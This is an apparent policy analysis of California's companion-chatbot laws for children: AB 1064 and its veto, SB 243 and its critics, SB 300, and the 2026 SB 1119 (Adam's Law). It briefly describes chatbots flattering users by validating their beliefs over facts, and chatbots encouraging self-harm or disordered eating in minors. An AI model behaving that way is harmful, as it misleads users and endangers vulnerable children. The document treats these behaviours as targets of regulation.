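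A coalition led by CCIA also objected to the rule against putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. In arguments reproduced by the California Legislature, it asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, or a child who asks if a sick parent will die. The second example isn't very persuasive, because a chatbot can kindly and accurately say that it doesn't know. The Santa example is harder to answer, because a chatbot that plays along does put the child's belief ahead of the facts, and the rule had no exception for harmless cases. Critics quoted in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* said that companies and regulators would have to decide what is true. That overstates the rule, which was about flattering users at the expense of accuracy and didn't penalise ordinary mistakes.

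Opponents argued that minors have a First Amendment right to receive information. CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2025) had already compared an earlier version of AB 1064 to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The September letter repeated the comparison and added that the bill was unconstitutionally vague. Writing for NetChoice, another trade group, Lilly (2025) opposed AB 1064 and four other bills on free expression grounds in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*.

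Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had answered the First Amendment argument in April. They said that courts routinely uphold comparable restrictions even for adults, and that children have weaker speech rights. They described the limits on chatbots as "content-neutral", meaning they didn't depend on what the chatbot said, and compared the rule on therapy to the ban on practising without a licence. They left open whether a chatbot's output is speech at all, a question the judge in *Garcia* declined to settle.

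This answer fits the September bill less well than the April one. Rules against encouraging violence or disordered eating depend on what a chatbot says, so a court might well have treated them as limits on content. The rule on sexual material had firmer support in *Ginsberg v. New York*, which staff cited. That 1968 decision upheld a ban on selling pornography to minors. The therapy and engagement rules were also easier to defend as regulation of a service or a design. A court could therefore have struck down parts of the bill and kept the rest under its severability clause. Newsom's message doesn't mention the First Amendment.

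No TJLP reply to the constitutional or overbreadth arguments against AB 1064 has been found. Its lawyers had opposed a First Amendment defence in *Garcia*, but there they were representing a client and arguing under product liability law.

### Whether AB 1064 would have been a ban

Bauer-Kahan told Axios that the bill targeted chatbots' most harmful characteristics and would still have allowed educational tools. The bill's text mostly supports her claim about educational tools, because it covered only chatbots that met all three conditions in its definition. A maths tutor that remembers which problems a pupil got wrong but talks only about maths meets the memory condition and neither of the others, so the bill wouldn't have applied to it. Nor would it have applied to most translation tools or to programs that detect early signs of dyslexia, which Newsday reported were among the products the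 industry said children would lose.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT was a harder case, because committee staff thought the definition covered the version that Adam Raine used. But its maker could have offered teenagers a version that met only two of the three conditions. CCIA came close to conceding this when it wrote that most chatbots would meet the memory condition "unless explicitly configured to retain no context". A company could also have kept the memory and removed the unprompted emotional questions. This option was risky because the wording was vague, and a company that misjudged what counted as an emotional question could have faced $25,000 per violation. Some companies might have decided it was simpler to block minors.

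For chatbots that met the definition, the bill was much closer to a ban than its supporters suggested. Common Sense said in its September releases that operators would need "guardrails", and *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, said the bill would stop children from using chatbots that "exhibit harmful features". But the bill's test was what a chatbot was foreseeably capable of doing, and on a strict reading even good guardrails would not have been enough. Only a looser reading would have kept well-tested companion chatbots available to minors.

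In April, staff wrote that "no AI product is truly banned under the bill", relying on an exception for products necessary to a child's health or safety. That exception was part of a system of risk tiers that the Assembly removed in May. In July, Common Sense Media itself praised the bill for "banning dangerous AI companions for young users".

Newsom therefore had good reason to fear a ban on companion chatbots as companies then built them. But in his message he warned of a ban on conversational AI in general, and the bill's text gives much weaker support for that fear. His argument about education depends on the wider ban, because a teenager can learn to use AI, and to question what it tells her, with a chatbot that never asks how she is feeling.

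## The criticisms of SB 243 and the 2026 law that followed

No statement by TJLP or Meetali Jain on the signed SB 243 has turned up. The well-known criticisms of the law came from other groups, mainly the Tech Oversight Project, the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch (AAP-CA) and Common Sense Media. The text of the statute supports some of these criticisms more than others. The most serious gap was the treatment of children whose age the operator doesn't know, which California dealt with in a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026.

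### What TJLP said that autumn

On September 10, 2025, the day the Assembly passed SB 243, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced a new director whose job would include legislative advocacy. In posts over the next seven weeks, it relayed Megan Garcia's testimony to the US Senate and mentioned a panel on chatbots and children that Garcia had joined with Jain. SB 243 is not mentioned in any of the posts found.

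TJLP signed a letter that autumn on a different California bill, AB 489, which deals with AI products presented as licensed health professionals. The Consumer Federation of America's *AB489 Coalition Letter* (2025) lists TJLP and Tech Oversight California as separate signatories. So TJLP was willing to take public positions on California AI bills at the time, but the letter isn't evidence of what it thought of SB 243.

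TJLP's lawsuits don't show what it thought of SB 243 either. In them, TJLP blames the design of chatbots, which SB 243 barely regulates, so it may have found the law too weak. But TJLP also represents injured families, and it could value a law that gives them a new right to sue.

### The objections from other groups

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, made the harshest criticism. The day after the final vote, KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) quoted her calling the bill "worse than doing nothing." That would be true only if the law's harms outweighed the benefits of its crisis referrals and right to sue.

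AAP-CA described the possible harm in a letter that Lima-Strong obtained, warning that the bill could "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not." This concern has some support, since both Garcia and Newsom described the law as stronger than it is when they reacted to its signing. But SB 243 also makes operators warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which should make parents more cautious. AAP-CA made its prediction before the law had any effect on parents, so only later evidence could show whether they have become less cautious.

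AAP-CA also feared a "harmful precedent for other states". By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Most of these laws came after California's, and nine take effect in 2027. They share SB 243's main themes of disclosure, crisis protocols and safeguards for minors. Their themes also include a ban on misrepresenting chatbots as licensed professionals, which SB 243 lacks, and they differ significantly in which products they cover and what they require. Other states evidently didn't just copy California, though a stronger California law might still have led to stronger laws elsewhere.

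The complaint about audits is the strongest. AAP-CA wrote that without audits and other protections the bill had lost, SB 243 "risks becoming an empty gesture". Operators write their own self-harm protocols, run their own detection software and count their own referrals. Without an audit, an outsider can read the published protocol but can't easily tell whether the chatbot follows it. A lawsuit could expose internal records, but only after somebody has been hurt.

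In its letter, the Tech Oversight Project attacked "industry-friendly exemptions" for video games and smart speakers. Both are narrower than the phrase suggests. The speaker exemption covers only devices that don't sustain a relationship across conversations, which probably wouldn't count as companion chatbots anyway. The game exemption matters more, because a child can grow attached to a character that talks only about the game, and the operator doesn't have to remind that child to take a break. However, the law still covers game characters that can discuss self-harm or sex.

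The same letter objected to delays. Haworth, in an article carried by ArcaMax, called one delay "an unacceptably long wait" and said children were dying now. The signed law delays only the annual report, which is due from July 2027. This keeps information from the public for eighteen months, which is a real drawback, but the crisis referrals and the duties toward known minors all began on January 1, 2026.

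Arguably the law's biggest weakness is that its extra protections for minors apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor. Lima-Strong's quotations from the September letters don't mention this. The law firm ZwillGen raised the problem in November 2025 and pointed to the age signals that app stores and operating systems will have to send under AB 1043. These signals sort users into four age bands, three of them for minors. According to the California Legislature's analysis of an early version of SB 1119, a developer that receives a signal counts as knowing the user's age range on every platform and point of access. A teenager who installed a chatbot's app would therefore still be a known minor when she used the same chatbot on its website.

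Other critics thought SB 243 did too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that its language was too broad and would invite First Amendment lawsuits. The American Innovators Network told Newsom that the bill "opens the door to speculative lawsuits" that small companies would struggle to handle.

### The case for signing it

Senator Steve Padilla told Lima-Strong that he wanted protections that were "operational" and could be in place by January, and that there would be none unless the legislature passed a bill and the governor signed it. He didn't claim that SB 243 was the strongest law possible.

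The veto of AB 1064 makes this argument more persuasive. If Padilla's bill had also failed, California would have entered 2026 without either law. But the veto doesn't show that Padilla had to give up the audits or the rule on addictive rewards to get Newsom's signature. AB 1064 was a different kind of bill, and Newsom never had to decide on the July version of SB 243.

The September amendments left the right to sue intact. That is the best answer to Jim Steyer of Common Sense, who called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" in comments reported by Newsday. The startup coalition's veto request also suggests that at least some companies expected the law to burden them. KFI's report could give readers the impression that the right to sue was removed, because it lists legal action among the original bill's features before describing the cuts.

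Steyer and Garcia also disagreed about the technology industry's influence on the bill. Steyer said legislators had "heavily watered down" the bill under pressure from the industry. Garcia, in the statement released by Senator Steve Padilla's office, said it was encouraging to have leaders who were "not influenced by big tech". She valued the law because it would finally require companies to protect users who express suicidal thoughts. The law's crisis referral duty addresses this for users of every age.

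OpenAI, TJLP's opponent in another case, joined TJLP's client in praising the signing, saying that California was "setting clear guardrails". Most of TJLP's allies on AB 1064 did not welcome the law.

### SB 243 since January 2026

There are no official figures yet on how SB 243 is working, because the first annual reports aren't due until July 2027. Until then, evidence has to come from operators' published protocols and private lawsuits. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death can't test the law, because he died in April 2025, before it took effect.

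Lawyers who advise companies have treated the law as a significant change. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* describes it as part of a new phase of regulation because it adds safety, governance and reporting duties to the disclosure rules that earlier laws relied on. The lawyers' views on what companies must do don't show whether the law has made any child safer.

In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Oduro (2026) sees a gap between how people use chatbots and current legislation, citing SB 243 and New York's law as examples. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill endorsed by more than 70 organisations, is based on the premise that chatbots are products and that companies should be held responsible for the harm they cause, as they would be for a faulty airbag.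 TJLP makes the same argument in court.

### The follow-up bills

After the veto, it was unclear what would satisfy Newsom. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Axios that she was open to talks with his administration about a bill that "strikes the right balance", and Common Sense planned to try again in 2026.

Padilla's SB 300 proposed modest repairs to SB 243, including changes to its rule on sexual content for minors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 300 would remove the words "institute reasonable measures" and extend the rule from visual material to "facilitating the exchange of" explicit material. These changes would do much to close the gap for written sexual role-play. The American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA called it premature and objected to how it would interact with the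 private right of action. The committee's summary of supporters doesn't include TJLP.

SB 300 would do little for children whose ages operators don't know, because their duties would depend on "actual knowledge". SB 1119 takes nearly the opposite approach.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. The name appears to refer to Adam Raine, whose parents TJLP represents. Senator Steve Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, who had written the two rival bills of 2025, wrote this one together with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. *A Victory for Children*, published by Padilla's office, reports that the three described it as the most comprehensive set of protections in the country for children who use chatbots. No TJLP position on the bill was found.

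The central change in the 2026 law is that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Operators therefore no longer benefit from not knowing their users' ages. The second option resembles the July 2025 version of SB 243, which protected children whose ages were unknown by giving every user the same notices and reminders.

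If an operator checks ages, adults have to go through the check too and may have to hand over personal information. If it doesn't, adults get a chatbot with restrictions meant for children. Companies that sell companionship to adults will probably prefer to check ages.

SB 1119 also avoids much of the problem that led Newsom to veto AB 1064. From 2027, AB 1064 would have kept users of unknown age away from any companion chatbot that failed the bill's safety test. Under SB 1119, an operator that hasn't determined a user's age can keep serving that user if it applies the protections.

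*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bills Newsom signed that day also limit chatbot sessions. These limits partly address the complaint that SB 243 had lost its rule against features that encourage heavy use. They restrict how long a child can talk to a chatbot, but not the rewards that make the child want to continue, which the lost rule covered.

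Several of the other criticisms still apply to SB 243. The act's official title, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), shows that the act adds a chapter on companion chatbots and children to the state's business code and amends only one section of SB 243, which contains the AI notice, the self-harm protocol and the duties toward known minors. The exemptions for games and smart speakers and the July 2027 reporting date are outside that section, so the act doesn't change them for the purposes of SB 243. It also leaves SB 243's private right of action in place.

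California statutes without an urgency clause take effect on the following January 1, so SB 1119's duties can begin no earlier than January 1, 2027. In the earlier example, a 15-year-old who has never given his age chats for seven hours. Under SB 243 alone, he gets a crisis referral but no reminders. Under SB 1119, the operator has to find out his age or give him a minor's protections anyway. He could still miss those protections if the operator checked his age and wrongly concluded that he was an adult.
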